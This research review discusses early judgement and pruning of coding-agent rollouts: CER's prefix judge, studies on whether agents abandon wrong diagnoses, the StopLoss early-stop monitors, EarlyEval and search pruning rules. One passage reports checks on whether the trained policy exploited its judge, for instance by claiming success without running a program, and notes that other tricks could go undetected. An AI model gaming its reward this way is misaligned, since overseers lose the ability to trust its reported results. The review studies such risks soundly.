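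A rate of 60.9% is better than it looks, because a single result is a noisy measure of a prefix's value. Suppose two prefixes have true success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When exactly one of them succeeds, it is the better prefix only 69% of the time, so even a perfect judge of value would disagree with the tests on 31% of such pairs. But the rate doesn't separate disagreement caused by luck after turn 40 from disagreement caused by bad judgement.

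If the judge's preference is right in 61 of 100 pairs, correct pushes outnumber wrong ones by 22, which is enough to learn from if the errors are scattered. *Before the Rollout Ends* proves that averaging over B independent groups shrinks such errors by a factor of √B, but the proof assumes no consistent bias like the one in the refund example for Precog-RM. Yao and colleagues report only the overall rate, so we don't know whether the judge's errors are concentrated in particular approaches.

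The paper checks for signs that the policy learned to exploit the judge. The policy submitted within 40 turns in 27.1% of rollouts, compared with 32.7% under TMax. Agents rarely claimed success without having run a program, and the rate was the same for all methods. These checks cover two obvious tricks, and a policy could learn others.

In 40.5% of the groups that CER trained on, all eight rollouts would have had the same outcome, so the tests can't confirm the judge's choices. Unlike GRPO, CER can still learn from these groups by rewarding the failure that came closest to a solution, which may be why it learned more from few tasks. But it can also reward a habit that makes no difference to the result.

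### Whether agents abandon a wrong diagnosis

Yao and colleagues explain why early judgement works. From reading the agents' attempts, they conclude that agents correct small mistakes, for instance by opening a more relevant file, but rarely give up a wrong first hypothesis about the cause of a bug. They don't say how many attempts they read or how often agents gave up a wrong hypothesis.

Other studies of coding agents partly support them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used annotators to examine 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, and recovery had become impossible by around step 12. But "impossible" means only that nobody observed a recovery, and the sample excluded runs that recovered. The runs also came from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

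*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 issues that no agent solved, even though their fixes were short. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they treated a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In another case, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, so an early judge would have rated that attempt too highly. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in stages, reports that agents rarely notice their earlier errors. Detection is the main obstacle, because agents can correct the errors they recognise.

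Early judgement can discard runs that would have succeeded. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), when the model Qwen3-Coder eventually produced a correct patch, its first patch was already correct in 82% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on a multilingual version. A judge that rejected every run with a wrong first patch would have lost the other 18% and 34% of successes, which came from later revisions. Some of these revisions may have fixed a detail within a correct diagnosis, so the figures don't refute Yao and colleagues.

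If agents do rarely change course, early judgement is easier because the outcome is largely settled by the time the judge scores the rollout. But training on early judgements may then have a drawback. Suppose two rollouts pursue the same wrong cause until turn 40. If both continued, one would reconsider at turn 55 and solve the issue, while the other would never reconsider. Rewards from the tests would distinguish them, but the judge receives only the two similar prefixes and scores both low. CER therefore gives no credit for late recovery. The policy also gets no practice at it, since no training rollout reaches turn 55, so this valuable skill could stay rare.

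This is an inference from the reward rule, and Yao and colleagues did not measure late recovery. The effect could also be smaller, for two reasons. Some of CER's criteria reward agents for dropping a disproved explanation before turn 40, and that habit might carry over to later turns. TMax-40 did reward the early turns of rollouts that recovered late, and it scored no better than CER. During training, complete rollouts became shorter with CER and longer with TMax. Yao and colleagues suggest that CER encourages cleaner work, but a policy that reconsidered less often would show the same trend. Counting how often each trained policy solves an issue after a wrong diagnosis at turn 40 would help decide between these explanations.

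### Judges that stop a single run

CER's judge compares attempts at the same stage. Deciding whether to stop a single run is harder, because the score must be interpretable without a comparison. Yao and colleagues scored 500 Nemotron attempts individually every ten turns. The average score rose from 0.43 at turn 10 to 0.85 at turn 100, although the outcomes were the same, so a fixed threshold would mostly separate attempts by length. When the scores were read as probabilities, their prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.755 at turn 10 and 3.514 at turn 100, both worse than the 0.693 from always answering 50%.

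In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested judges on this harder task by replaying finished runs from SWE-bench Verified and counting the successful ones the judges would have stopped. The judges were general-purpose models that read the three most recent actions and their results. Liang and colleagues compared them with StopLoss, a set of five 7-billion-parameter models they had trained on the outcomes of past runs. They set each method's threshold so that it stopped at most 5% of successful runs in a separate sample. The last column gives the change in cost per solved issue, including the cost of monitoring.

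| Agent | Monitor | Successes kept, % | Failures stopped, % | Cost change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 99.0 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.8 | 14.3 | +8.4 |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.5 | 24.4 | +38.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.8 | 20.2 | +116.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 100.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 32.3 | +34.7 |

The GPT judges stopped 8% to 11% of the successful runs and made each solved issue more expensive. StopLoss was safe here mainly because it rarely stopped a run. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it cut the cost per solved issue by 24.2% for the GPT agent but stopped 27.8% of the successful runs (about 40 of 144), more than five times the intended rate. A threshold that is safe on one set of tasks can therefore stop many successful runs on another, and the cost per solved issue can fall even when many solutions are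 lost.

### Early prediction without a language model

A much simpler predictor does well when the aim is to measure agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops benchmark runs early and records the predicted result. It uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Their inputs include counts of edits, errors and repeated actions, along with summaries of the text. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early, predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of the steps. Agents' measured success rates shifted by 1.1 points on average. A small fine-tuned language model used in place of the trees was 90.7% accurate and saved 17.9% of the steps.

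Part of this accuracy may come from knowing which issues are hard, which the trees can learn from other agents' runs on the same 500 issues. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, tested StopLoss on unfamiliar issues. Knowing how hard an issue is wouldn't help to choose between eight rollouts of it. Shi and colleagues intend the method for comparing agents during development and recommend full runs for published scores.

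Simple rules also held up well in *Not Worth Another Token* (Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that search the web and write a report. Here pruning removes lines of search within one attempt. The best rule for cutting costs, maximal marginal relevance, scores a finding x by its similarity to the question q, minus its similarity to the closest finding c already kept:

score(x) = λ × sim(x, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(x, c)

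Across 100 questions, applying this rule after each search cut token use by 69%, while a language model's rating of the reports fell only from 57.8 to 56.6. A score for how well the reports covered the key points without contradicting them fell further, from 70.2 to 63.5, so pruning lost useful material.

Kolukuluru and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which searches were worth starting. Combined with a simple novelty rule at the later stages, it produced reports rated 58.1 with 61% fewer tokens, but they covered the key points less well, at 51.8. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network consistently beat the best simple rules. But the test was unfair to learned pruning, because the network was trained on only 360 decisions from 34 runs, with labels from runs that used one of the simple rules. They also didn't compare the rules with a search that starts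 fewer branches, so the results don't show that any of these rules beats a smaller search budget.

### Use by developers

A limited search found no developer saying that it prunes rollouts with a learned verifier when training frontier models. The examples of learned early stopping in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues are research methods. The survey also describes DeepScaleR, a training run that saved compute by capping outputs at a fixed length, first 8,000 tokens, then 16,000 and finally 24,000. The run took about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 if it had used the full length throughout. Developers publish little about how they train their largest models, so some may use learned pruning without saying so.
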